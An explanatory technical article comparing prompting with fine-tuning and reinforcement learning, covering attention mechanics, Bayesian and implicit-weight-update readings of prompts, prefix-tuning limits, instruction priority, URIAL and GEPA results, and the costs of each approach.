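Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* by saving the successful answers from GRPO runs and using them for SFT, either in their original order or shuffled. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learning to program, final success rates averaged 12.4 points below each problem's best level with the original order and 4.3 points below with the shuffled order. A live reinforcement learning run cannot use answers the model has not yet produced, but it can mix in earlier successes.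 Doing so reduced the forgetting, and final accuracy was as good or better.

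## What an instruction in the prompt does

An instruction in the prompt changes the probabilities of the next token while the weights stay fixed.

### From instruction to next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has two main parts. Attention mixes information from earlier positions into each position. A small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. After the last block, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute one logit for every token in the vocabulary, then converts these logits into probabilities for the next token.

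Instructions take effect through attention. At each position i, the weights produce three vectors: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The program compares the query with the keys of all positions up to i and uses the results to average their values:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_r e^{q_i \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad t_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j,$$

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The shares $A_{ij}$ add up to 1.

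Suppose a model is about to name a unit of distance, and one attention head gives "far" 60% of its attention and "Paris" 40%. If the word "metric" is added earlier in the text and receives 25%, the other two shares shrink to 45% and 30%. The head's output is then a quarter of the value vector for "metric" plus three-quarters of the old output. The MLP and all the later blocks work on this altered vector, so the final logits differ too. In the invented example where "Use metric units" raised the share of metric answers from 20% to 95%, the logit for "km" would go from 1.39 below the logit for "miles" to 2.94 above it, if the choice between those two tokens alone determined whether the answer was metric.

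An instruction in the prompt does not change the model's weights. Chat programs usually keep the prompt's keys and values in memory to avoid recomputing them for every token, but this cache is specific to one conversation.

### Counting to 64

Putting text in a model's prompt can have quite different effects from training the model on that text. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, illustrate this with the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with this list in its prompt gives a very high probability to 64 as the next number. A model fine-tuned on the list does not give 64 a high probability at first, but it starts to predict the next numbers if the text continues to count.

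If C is the list and X is the text to be predicted, the prompted model gives P(X | C), the probability that X follows C. Fine-tuning on C instead changes P(X), the probabilities the model assigns to text in general, and makes texts that resemble C more likely. Since the list starts at 1, the fine-tuned model becomes more likely to produce a list that also starts at 1.

Fine-tuning a model on the sentence "Use metric units" would mainly make it more likely to write that sentence. To train a model to answer in metric units, a developer has to train it on answers, either by supplying metric ones or by rewarding them. Askell and colleagues developed context distillation, which starts from a prompt and trains the model to answer without it as it would have answered with it.

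### Prompting as Bayesian updating

Bayes' rule describes how to revise a probability in the light of evidence. Applied to a prompt, it treats the instruction c as evidence about which answer will follow:

$$\pi(y \mid c, x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y)}{p(c \mid x)} \;\propto\; \pi(y \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y).$$

The first factor is the answer's probability without the instruction, known as the prior. The second, the likelihood, is how probable the instruction would be in a text where request x receives answer y. The best policy under a KL penalty has the same form, as taking logarithms shows:

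$$\log \pi(y \mid c, x) = \log \pi(y \mid x) + \log p(c \mid x, y) + \text{const},$$

$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x, y)}{\beta} + \text{const}.$$

So log p(c | x, y) stands where r/β stands in training.

Suppose a model answers formally 10% of the time, and an instruction is 20 times as likely to appear before a formal answer as before an informal one. The instruction raises the odds of a formal answer from 1:9 to 20:9, a probability of 20/29, or 69%. KL-penalised training would have the same 69% as its optimum if every formal answer scored β ln 20, or about 3β, more than every informal one. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the gap is only 0.06 points. The invented metric instruction is stronger evidence because it multiplies the odds by 76.

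Korbak and colleagues apply this reading to RLHF in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). They imagine observing that an answer is optimal, with a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, and update the original model on that observation. Maximising reward with a KL penalty then amounts to bringing the policy as close as possible to the updated distribution. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as the log likelihood. Korbak and colleagues absorb β into the reward. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) write it out, and the latter proves the result for whole sequences of states. β sets how much the evidence counts. Halving it squares the factor of 20, giving 400, and raises the formal answer's probability to 98%.

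*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025) also gives a reason to expect pretrained models to behave roughly like this. It considers a model trained to predict sequences from many sources. The best possible predictor keeps a probability for each source, revises it with every token, and averages the sources' predictions, weighted by those probabilities. A network that minimises its prediction error approaches this behaviour without anyone programming it in. On this view, a prompt works by making some sources more probable than others. GPT-3's reply to the request for a story about a frog fits this view.

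### Where the Bayesian reading fails

Bayes' rule requires all the probabilities to come from one joint distribution over instructions, requests and answers. Even a base model only approximates this. Its π(y | x) is the probability of y in a text that starts with x, which differs from the probability of y when x follows some unknown instruction.

An assistant's probabilities for prompts and replies may be much less consistent with each other than a pretrained model's. Developers typically train assistants on the replies, so nothing keeps the probabilities of system prompts and user messages consistent with those of the replies. Preference training raises or lowers π(y | c, x) according to the reward, whether or not the resulting probabilities are consistent. For example, a model trained to ignore commands inside a quoted web page should give them no weight, even if such a command would strongly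 predict a compliant answer in ordinary text. Askell and colleagues warned in 2021 that prompt design might not carry over so simply to models trained with a mixture of methods, including reinforcement learning.

It is still possible to calculate how much an instruction changes the log-probability of each answer. This difference just need not be the likelihood of anything. *On the Transformations across Reward Model, Parameter Update, and In-Context Prompt* (2024) puts it to use anyway. It applies the same implied-reward formula as DPO to any two models, as if KL-penalised training had turned one into the other. The same model with and without a prompt can serve as the pair:

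$$\hat r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid c, x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} .$$

For the metric instruction, the implied reward gap between a metric and a non-metric answer is β ln 76, or about 4.3β. The paper lists earlier methods that fit this pattern. One favours faithful answers by comparing a model with and without a supporting document. Another compares a prompt that encourages safety with one that discourages it. The resulting reward can steer a different model.

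The comparison with training also holds only at the optimum π\*, which a real training run may not reach. Genewein and colleagues caution that limited data, imperfect training and unfamiliar inputs can make large models deviate from the Bayesian ideal.

### A context as a temporary change of weights

Prompting and training can also be compared inside the network. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove that a transformer block given a context produces exactly the same output as that block without the context but with slightly different MLP weights.

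Let a be the output of attention at some position without the context, and a + δ the output with it. The MLP begins by multiplying this vector by a weight matrix W. The aim is to find a change ΔW that makes W + ΔW treat a as W treats a + δ. The smallest such change is

$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\, a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}, \qquad \text{since} \qquad (W + \Delta W)\,a = Wa + W\delta = W(a + \delta).$$

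This matrix has rank one, meaning it is the product of two vectors. It doesn't change W's effect on any vector at right angles to a. The proof assumes that a is nonzero. In blocks with shortcut connections, which real transformers have, a bias vector must also change.

In a two-dimensional example, W leaves every vector unchanged and the context moves attention's output from (2, 0) to (2, 1). The formula gives a ΔW that produces this move by adding half of the first number to the second. At the next token, attention's output is (0, 2) without the context and (1, 2) with it. The old ΔW adds half of zero, which leaves (0, 2) unchanged, so this token needs a new ΔW. An instruction therefore corresponds to a different weight change for every token, whereas training makes one change that applies to all of them.

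Dherin and colleagues call the update implicit because the computer never calculates ΔW when it runs a prompt. They tested the algebra on a 10-layer transformer trained to solve linear regression problems from examples in its prompt, and the two computations agreed to about one part in a million. They also fine-tuned the MLP weights on the same examples. The fine-tuning and implicit updates reduced the error at similar rates and pointed in similar directions. This suggests that for such problems the context has some of the same effects as training, though linear regression is very different from following instructions in English.

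Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the proof to every token position, to blocks beyond the first and to the normalisation layers that real models use. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, covered the designs of Gemma, Llama and mixture-of-experts models. They asked Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars by a slightly annoyed robot. They then replaced the text with weight changes, which they recomputed before each token. In 32-bit arithmetic, the altered model chose the same tokens as the original. In bfloat16, it matched 87.5% of them, or all of them with a numerically more stable version of the changes.

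This saves no computing, because calculating each change requires first running the model with the full context. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi and colleagues (2025) instead fitted one reusable change that approximates a prompt's effect over many completions. They tried it on detoxification, translation, recalling capitals and adding new facts. A developer who replaces a prompt with a fixed change is editing the model, so the effect persists.

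The equivalence holds for any context, including nonsense, and for any weights, including the random ones a model has before training. It therefore cannot explain why a model obeys an instruction. Goldwaser and colleagues make the related point that proving weight changes can reproduce a context's effect does not show that the transformer carries out a learning algorithm.

### What prompts cannot make fixed weights do

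Even if a prompt is equivalent to a change of weights, the model's existing attention weights limit which changes it can produce, so prompting cannot achieve everything training can. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) showed how restrictive this limit is by using prefix-tuning, a stronger technique than ordinary prompting. In prefix-tuning, a developer trains a few vectors and inserts them ahead of the text in every attention layer. A suitable prefix can reproduce the effect of any written prompt, so the limits of prefixes also apply to prompts.

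In the example with "metric", the ratio between the shares of "far" and "Paris" was 3:2 before and after. This is true of any prefix in a single attention layer. If a prefix of one vector takes a share α, the output becomes

$$t_i' = \alpha\, v_{\text{prefix}} + (1 - \alpha)\, t_i .$$

The prefix can receive attention and add its own value vector, but it cannot reorder the attention among the other tokens, which fine-tuning can do by changing the matrices that produce the queries and keys.

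Petrov and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. Fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy. Prefix-tuning for descending order had 0% accuracy, because the model still attended to the smallest digits first. When they trained a model on four tasks at once (sorting up, sorting down, adding one and adding two), prefixes could select any of the four with accuracies of 90% to 98%.

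A prefix could combine skills. In a 40-layer version, a prefix led the model to sort a list and add one to each digit with 93% accuracy, although this combined task was absent from training. Accuracy was only 1% on another new task, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs. The limit is less strict in deep models because a prefix changes the vectors that later layers receive and so can alter their attention. The failure at counting occurrences suggests that this indirect effect did not help much here.

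Genewein and colleagues obtained a similar result with coin flips. They trained small networks on sequences from coins with every possible bias, then tried to adapt the networks to particular coins. For a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time, six trained prefix vectors gave optimal predictions. No sequence of six actual flips did as well, because starting from a uniform prior, the best estimate of the chance of heads is 12.5% after six tails and 25% after one head and five tails.

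The second target was a coin that lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, each bias being equally likely. No prefix worked well enough, even with 25 vectors, but fine-tuning all the weights did. In the Bayesian reading, prefixes fail because any series of flips concentrates the probability around one bias. Three heads and three tails, for instance, concentrate it around 50%, which is neither of the two possible values.

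*On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) reviews a proof that prefixes can make a pretrained transformer approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences. Such proofs are compatible with Petrov and colleagues' result, despite seeming to contradict it, because they concern different weights. A mathematician can choose weights that make the model use the prefix as a program or a lookup table, and the prefix can then specify any such function. Petrov and colleagues start with the weights that ordinary training produces.

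Written prompts are also limited by their number. With a vocabulary of three tokens, there are 27 ways to assign a one-token reply to each one-token request, but only three one-token instructions. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that, for some sets of requests, no transformer with fixed weights can be prompted to produce every possible set of answers, even if the prompt's length may grow as any fixed power of the answers' length. Finding the best prompt is also NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

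It is hard to judge how much these results restrict a modern assistant, because its training covered an enormous range of tasks. Genewein and colleagues concede that at this scale it is difficult to say what counts as new. The one-layer sorter failed when asked for descending order, but that request is trivial for a model that has seen both orders. The results do support the narrower claim that a prompt selects and combines what training has put into the weights, so further training can widen what prompts can do.

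### Obedience and priority are trained

Language models learn to follow instructions through training. A base model can do this to some extent, because requests in ordinary text often come before their fulfilment. Preference training strengthens this ability, as InstructGPT's stronger response to instructions about toxicity suggests.

A model gives the system prompt priority over the user's message only because it was trained to. As Petrov and colleagues note, a transformer has no separation between system prompt, user input and response. It processes them as one sequence, and attention can draw on any earlier position. Developers therefore put special tokens around each part to mark whose text it is, but the model has to learn in training what these tokens mean, as it does with any others.

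To teach a model which part of the prompt takes priority, a developer can write prompts in which the system prompt and the user's message conflict. For example, the system prompt requires metric units and the user asks for miles. The developer rewards answers that follow the instruction meant to take priority. Training on many such conflicts changes how strongly a piece of text affects the answer, depending on the markers around it. Reversing the rewards would produce a model that gives the user's message priority.

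The system prompt should not always override the user's request. An operator may intend "Use metric units" as a default that an American cook can override, and "Do not reveal customers' addresses" as a restriction that nobody can. Both instructions appear in the same place in the prompt with the same markers, so the model has to tell them apart by their content. A model trained on too few examples of one kind may treat defaults as restrictions, or restrictions as defaults.

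### Many instructions and long conversations

The more instructions a prompt contains, the more likely an answer is to break at least one of them. If a model follows each instruction 98% of the time, and its failures are independent, it follows all of 20 instructions in 67% of answers. If it follows each one 95% of the time, that falls to 36%. Instructions can also interfere with one another. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT did worse on requests with several explicit constraints, such as a request for a list of ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

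An instruction can also receive a smaller share of attention as a conversation gets longer. Suppose a token in the instruction gets 100 times as much attention as any other token. It receives half of the attention among 100 other tokens, but only about 1% among 10,000. A model can compensate by giving the instruction a higher attention score, up to the maximum its parameters allow.

Yu and colleagues prove that if the answer grows much faster than the prompt, the prompt's average effect on the probability of each token shrinks towards zero, though the early part of the answer may still depend heavily on the prompt. If the prompt is instead vastly longer than the answer, it can outweigh the request, so that different requests with the same length and last token get the same answer. The theorems do not give a length at which either problem starts in a real model. Current assistants answer short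 questions sensibly after system prompts of several thousand words, so the second problem must begin well beyond that length.

The first theorem is also compatible with good behaviour late in a long answer, because it compares the probabilities with and without the prompt when the earlier part of the answer is the same in both cases. After ten paragraphs in kilometres, the earlier text already makes kilometres likely, and the original instruction adds little. An instruction that rarely applies is not reinforced in this way. If a system prompt includes an instruction for handling refunds and the first refund comes up after 200 messages about something else, no earlier reply has set an example. Earlier replies can also reinforce mistakes, since a reply in miles makes the next one more likely to be in miles.

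In long conversations with Claude Opus 5, Anthropic may add a reminder that puts the instructions close to the next answer again. The reminder can help only to the extent that training has taught the model to follow it.

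## Task performance: training against prompting

A prompt can draw only on what a model's weights already contain, but a large model's weights contain a great deal, so how much training adds beyond a good prompt has to be measured. Experiments disagree, largely because some compare a long training run with an hour of prompt writing, while others compare a thorough search for prompts with a short training run.

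### InstructGPT and a prompted GPT-3

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 given a few-shot prompt, which places worked examples before the request. To write the prompt, two of the researchers each spent an hour with GPT-3 and submitted two candidates. The team used the candidate whose answers scored highest on the reward model.

Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to plain GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, and to prompted GPT-3's in 71%. In the Bradley–Terry model, these rates correspond to score gaps of 1.73 and 0.90, so the prompt closed roughly half of the gap between plain GPT-3 and InstructGPT.

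InstructGPT had gone through both SFT and reinforcement learning, so the remaining gap doesn't measure preference training alone. Comparing it with the SFT model comes closer, and InstructGPT won that comparison 73% of the time. It beat the prompted GPT-3 slightly less often, even though the SFT model ranked above the prompted GPT-3 overall. These win rates don't quite fit on a single scale, so "half of the gap" is a rough figure.

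Training also needs suitable data to beat a prompt. OpenAI fine-tuned two versions of GPT-3, each on about a million examples from a public collection of language tasks, FLAN or T0. Labellers rated these models about as highly as the prompted GPT-3, and below the SFT model, which had learned from 13,000 prompts. The public collections consist largely of tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering. Those two kinds of task made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

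The test requests came from people using earlier InstructGPT models, which may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. But InstructGPT also did better than plain GPT-3 on requests customers wrote for GPT-3. It made better use of some instructions too. When a prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if they were unsure, InstructGPT tended to avoid confident falsehoods better than GPT-3 did.

### Three examples instead of tuning

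Lin, Ravichander and colleagues argued in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) that a strong base model may need little or no tuning to act as an assistant. They had the chat version of Llama 2 answer 1,000 requests, then checked how the base model ranked each token of the answers, given the same preceding text. The base model ranked the chat model's token first in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and the openings of safety warnings. Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning mainly teaches an assistant's manner, while the knowledge comes from pretraining.

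This measure can understate the effect of tuning, because the base model always continues text that the tuned model has begun. In a 200-token answer, the other 7.8% is about 16 tokens, and any one of them could decide whether the model helps or refuses. Still, the result suggests that a prompt might be enough to start a base model in the right style.

Lin and colleagues' prompt, URIAL, contains a general description of a helpful and harmless assistant and three polished examples, 1,011 tokens in all. In one example, a user asks about torturing a friend who stole money, and the assistant sympathises, explains the ethical problem and suggests alternatives. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety. Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, compared with 4.44 for its developer's SFT version. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 4.74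 with URIAL and 4.67 after RLHF. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 did slightly worse with URIAL (4.33) than after RLHF (4.47), but far better than with a bare question-and-answer template (2.90). Lin and colleagues still thought that coding, mathematics and work as an agent might need training.

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with nine base models. They used MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 scores a model's first answer and its answer to a follow-up question, each out of 10. The table shows five of the nine models.

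| Model | URIAL, first turn | Tuned, first turn | URIAL, second turn | Tuned, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL outscored tuning on the first turn for only two of the nine models, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. On the second turn it scored lower for all nine, partly because its examples contain only one exchange each. When Zhao and colleagues added examples with two exchanges, the second-turn score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.31 to 6.71, which closed more than half of the gap to the tuned model's 7.73.

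URIAL's results are partly due to its decoding settings, which always select the most likely token and penalise repetition. With these settings, the untuned Mistral 7B v0.2 scored about 6.5 on the first turn without any examples and 7.0 with URIAL. The tuned version scored well across a wide range of settings. Tuning seems to have made poor continuations so unlikely that random sampling rarely selects them.

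The content of the examples also matters. Llama 3.1 8B scored 7.81 on the first turn with six good examples, but 2.13 when their answers were attached to the wrong questions.

These comparisons set a handful of examples in the prompt against tuning on far more data. To remove that difference, Zhao and colleagues used the same high-quality examples for prompting and for SFT. For Mistral, the two methods did equally well on the first turn with up to 50 examples, and SFT kept improving with more. For Llama 3.1 8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and SFT needed 2,000 to 4,000 to match the best prompt. Adding examples to the prompt stopped helping after about 30. It also made second-turn answers worse, sometimes worse than with no prompt, whereas SFT on the same single exchanges improved them. This is the clearest evidence in the dispute that a few good examples help about as much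 in the prompt as in training, but that training can use many more of them and carries over better to longer conversations.

Later work has tested models that already have an assistant's manner, to which more training should add little if it teaches only manner. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, used reinforcement learning to train the assistant Qwen3-8B to predict the output of computer programs (a task called CodeIO). This training raised its accuracy from 22.8% to 41.4%. Without it, the best prompt found by an automatic search raised accuracy to 30.2%. Reinforcement learning may still have been drawing out skills from pretraining, but if so, it drew out more of them than the prompt did.

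### Searching for a better prompt

Reinforcement learning uses thousands of attempts at a task, so a prompt that someone wrote in an hour is a weak baseline. Prompt optimisers make the comparison fairer by refining the prompt over repeated attempts too. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of the best known.

1. The program runs the model with a current prompt on a small batch of tasks, three in their experiments.
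2. A language model reads the prompt, the attempts, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message, and proposes a new prompt.
3. If the new prompt does better on the same batch, the program tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to a pool.
4. The program picks the next prompt to revise from those that achieve the best score on at least one validation task, favouring prompts that lead on many.

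The last step keeps the search from using its whole budget on one prompt that did well early. On four tasks, scores rose by 6.1 points when the search always revised the prompt with the best average score, and by 12.4 points when it used GEPA's rule.

The resulting prompts often read like a manual. One began as a one-line instruction to write a search query from a question and a summary of the first document found. The final version explained that the second search should look for what the first had missed. For example, if the summary gave the population of a small parish but the question was about the whole region, the query should name the region.

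Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3-8B. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts for each task.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (finding documents to check a claim) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (answering without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
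| IFBench (precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA outscored GRPO on five of six tasks, and by 5.9 points on average. The two document-search tasks account for 5.4 of those points, and the methods were nearly level on average across the other four. GRPO scored higher only on AIME, by six points, or nine answers out of 150.

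The paper's best-known figure, that GEPA used up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO, comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. That prompt raised the score by only 1.7 points, and GRPO lowered the score slightly, so IFBench is a poor task for comparing how fast the two learn. Over whole runs, GEPA used about a sixth as many rollouts as GRPO. It used most of them for validation and learned from far fewer.

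GEPA and GRPO also learned from different feedback. On HotpotQA, GEPA's feedback listed the documents still to be found at each stage, whereas GRPO received only a score, so GEPA got more information from each attempt. The ability to use such feedback is a real advantage of learning in words, but because the feedback differed, the result does not show how prompts and weights would compare if both learned from the same signal.

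### How far GEPA's advantage extends

GRPO gained one point on HotpotQA in 24,000 rollouts, which suggests that the run was too short or poorly configured. Tiwari, Agrawal and colleagues later gave reinforcement learning many more rollouts on the same model, Qwen3-8B. On CodeIO, it used about 280,000, nearly twelve times as many, and beat the GEPA prompt by 11 points. On HoVer-hard, a difficult version of the claim-checking task, the model started at 2.6% and reached 19.7% with reinforcement learning, compared with 10.1% with the GEPA prompt. So GEPA tends to do better when rollouts are limited, but reinforcement learning can overtake it given enough of them.

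Agrawal and colleagues used LoRA, which saves computing resources by training only small matrices added to the model. This choice might have limited GRPO's performance, so they also trained all the weights on a shortened version of HoVer and found a similar gap. LoRA is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gap on HoVer, but they did not repeat the check on the other five tasks.

There is little evidence on larger models. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) found that reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many model calls as GEPA to converge. But they had deliberately built flaws into the rewards, so a high score was not always a sign of good work. On OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, Agrawal and colleagues could compare GEPA only with other prompt optimisers. GEPA raised the model's average from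 53.0 to 65.2. Prompts they had developed on Qwen3-8B also raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9 points without any changes, whereas new weights trained for Qwen could not have been used in GPT-4.1 mini.

The kind of task matters at least as much as size. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) notes that prompt optimisers often behave erratically across tasks and models. In *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026), GEPA did not improve results on AMC, another mathematics competition, because the model already scored near the maximum with the starting prompt.

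Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, give a statistical explanation for some of the failures. They trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write system prompts for another. Scores rose on IFBench but stayed flat on AIME, and GEPA showed the same pattern. To choose between prompts, an optimiser has to see a difference in their scores, but these scores vary for two reasons. For a single question, N prompts and M answers per prompt, the expected variance is

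$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{N}\Big)\,\frac{\mathrm{mean}\big[p_n(1-p_n)\big]}{M} \;+\; \mathrm{mean}\big[(p_n-\bar p)^2\big],$$

where $p_n$ is the chance of a correct answer with prompt n, $\bar p$ is the average of these chances, and each mean is over the N prompts. The first term comes from luck in drawing the answers, and the second from real differences between the prompts. On IFBench the second term is larger, and on AIME the first. Suppose a model solves each of 30 problems about half the time, and one prompt is truly two points better than another. With two answers to each problem, the worse prompt will come out ahead about four times in ten.

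Testing prompts on more problems reduces the effect of chance, but on AIME it also shrinks the real differences between prompts, because a prompt that helps with one problem may hurt on another. Gao and colleagues got better results by optimising on just two AIME problems, chosen because performance on them depended heavily on the prompt. The resulting prompt also helped on other reasoning tests.

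A prompt search can also be too short to change the starting prompt. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), 15 of 21 GEPA runs with a budget of 250 model calls ended with the same five-word prompt they started from. With 1,000 calls, 5% did.

GEPA's best prompt is also not necessarily the best one available. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) used GRPO to train a 9-billion-parameter model to write prompts for a frozen 20-billion-parameter one. The prompt writer saw ten attempts at a task and was rewarded for how well its new prompt worked. On the Enigmata puzzles, the frozen model scored 51.6% with these prompts, compared with 44.8% with prompts by GPT-5.6 Sol and about 35% with the original prompt. RLPE also beat GEPA on Enigmata and on a set of hard reasoning problems, but GEPA won on a planning test, by 50.8% to 46.6%. So when training a model with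 reinforcement learning beats giving it a GEPA prompt by ten points, a better prompt might recover some of the difference.

### Adapting the prompt and the weights together

Developers can combine training and prompting, as Tiwari and colleagues did by alternating them in a method called Fast-Slow Training. The prompt optimiser GEPA first searches for prompts that suit the current weights, and the method keeps several. Reinforcement learning then updates the weights for six steps, dividing the rollouts for each problem among these prompts. After that, GEPA searches again, starting from the previous prompts.

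This method matched reinforcement learning's best result in a third of the steps on CodeIO and HoVer-hard, and in about 70% of the steps on mathematics. It also reached higher final scores on CodeIO (43.7% against 41.4%) and HoVer-hard (22.9% against 19.7%).

To test whether a good prompt during training was enough to explain the improvement, the researchers ran GEPA once on the original model and kept the resulting prompt throughout reinforcement learning. The model performed better at first, but the final results were no better than with reinforcement learning alone, at 41.5% on CodeIO and 19.3% on HoVer-hard. A larger budget for the initial search made no difference. Updating the prompts less often during joint training reduced the benefit. On HoVer-hard, accuracy fell from 22.9% with a search every six steps to 20.4% with one every 48.

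They also tried the opposite order, running GEPA after reinforcement learning. The next table gives results for 221 HoVer-hard test problems, with eight answers to each. The results differ a little from the figures above because the test was different.

| Weights | Prompt | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| original | from joint training | 10.6% |
| from joint training | original | 11.6% |
| from reinforcement learning alone | original | 16.4% |
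| from joint training | tuned for the original weights | 17.9% |
| from reinforcement learning alone | tuned for these weights afterwards | 19.3% |
| from joint training | from joint training | 21.2% |

Replacing the jointly trained prompt with one tuned for the original model lowered performance by 3.3 points. So a prompt that suits one set of weights can work less well with the next, which is consistent with reports that old instructions work badly on new models. The mismatched prompt still performed much better than the original prompt, so most of its benefit carried over.

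Joint training also makes part of the model's skill depend on the prompt. With the original prompt, the jointly trained weights scored 11.6%, well below the 16.4% from reinforcement learning alone, so a developer who trains this way has to keep the prompt that was trained with the weights. Joint training beat tuning a prompt afterwards by only 1.9 points, or about four of the 221 problems. On mathematics, nearly all the improvement came from the weights. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this result to a starting model that was poor at following instructions.

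Joint training learns faster partly because a prompt can produce the first successes for reinforcement learning to build on. On an artificial task of finding a path through a graph, which the starting model almost never solved, reinforcement learning alone made no progress for about 250 steps. With joint training, GEPA used written feedback on where each path had gone wrong to write instructions that helped the model solve a few problems, and the reward began to rise around step 50.

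Joint training also changed the weights less, with a KL divergence from the original model up to 70% lower than with reinforcement learning alone at the same accuracy. The jointly trained models were better at learning new tasks. A model trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning alone scored near 0% after further reinforcement learning on HoVer-hard, whereas a jointly trained model learned the new task almost as well as the original model did.

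On CodeIO, the prompt searches increased the number of rollouts per step by 45% and the time per step from 163 to 329 seconds. Joint training needed only a third as many steps to match reinforcement learning, so it took about two-thirds of the time overall.

### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

The tasks so far mostly test skills. Prompting has a different advantage when a model must reason from new facts. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) made up facts that no model could have seen in pretraining. They either fine-tuned models on these facts or put them in the prompt, then asked questions that required a further inference, such as reversing a relation or combining two statements. Models generally drew several of these inferences more flexibly when the facts were in the prompt than when they had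 been fine-tuned on them.

Suppose a model is fine-tuned on the sentence "Orla's teacher is Bram". This makes "Bram" more likely after "Orla's teacher is", but it does not directly make "Orla" more likely as the answer to "Whom does Bram teach?" If the sentence is in the prompt instead, attention can link the two names whichever one the question mentions.

Prompting does not always have the advantage. Fine-tuned models could handle some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues also improved fine-tuning by having a model reason about the facts in its prompt and adding the inferences to the training data. A prompt is simpler for a few facts that change often, but a large body of knowledge may not fit in one.

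### Data, running costs and reversal

| | Prompt | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data | three examples for URIAL; 1,839 to 7,051 rollouts per task for GEPA | about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations and 33,000 with rankings for InstructGPT; tens or hundreds of thousands of rollouts for reinforcement learning on one task |
| Cost of each call | extra input tokens, 1,011 for URIAL | no extra tokens |
| Access needed | permission to send requests | the weights, or a training service from their owner |
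| Reversal | delete or edit the text | restore an earlier copy or train again |

The data row compares data used for different jobs. InstructGPT's data was used to train one model to handle requests of every kind, while each GEPA run produced a prompt for one task. URIAL also relies on what its authors learned about good answers by studying models that others had tuned.

Searching for a prompt can be cheap. GEPA's runs on GPT-4.1 mini cost $86 in total for all six tasks. But the prompt adds to the cost of every call. At Claude Fable 5.2's price, a prompt as long as URIAL would cost about $8,100 per million calls. If a $1,000 training run made that prompt unnecessary, it would pay for itself after about 124,000 calls. Caching the computation for a fixed prompt lowers the prompt's cost, so the training run would need more calls to pay for itself.

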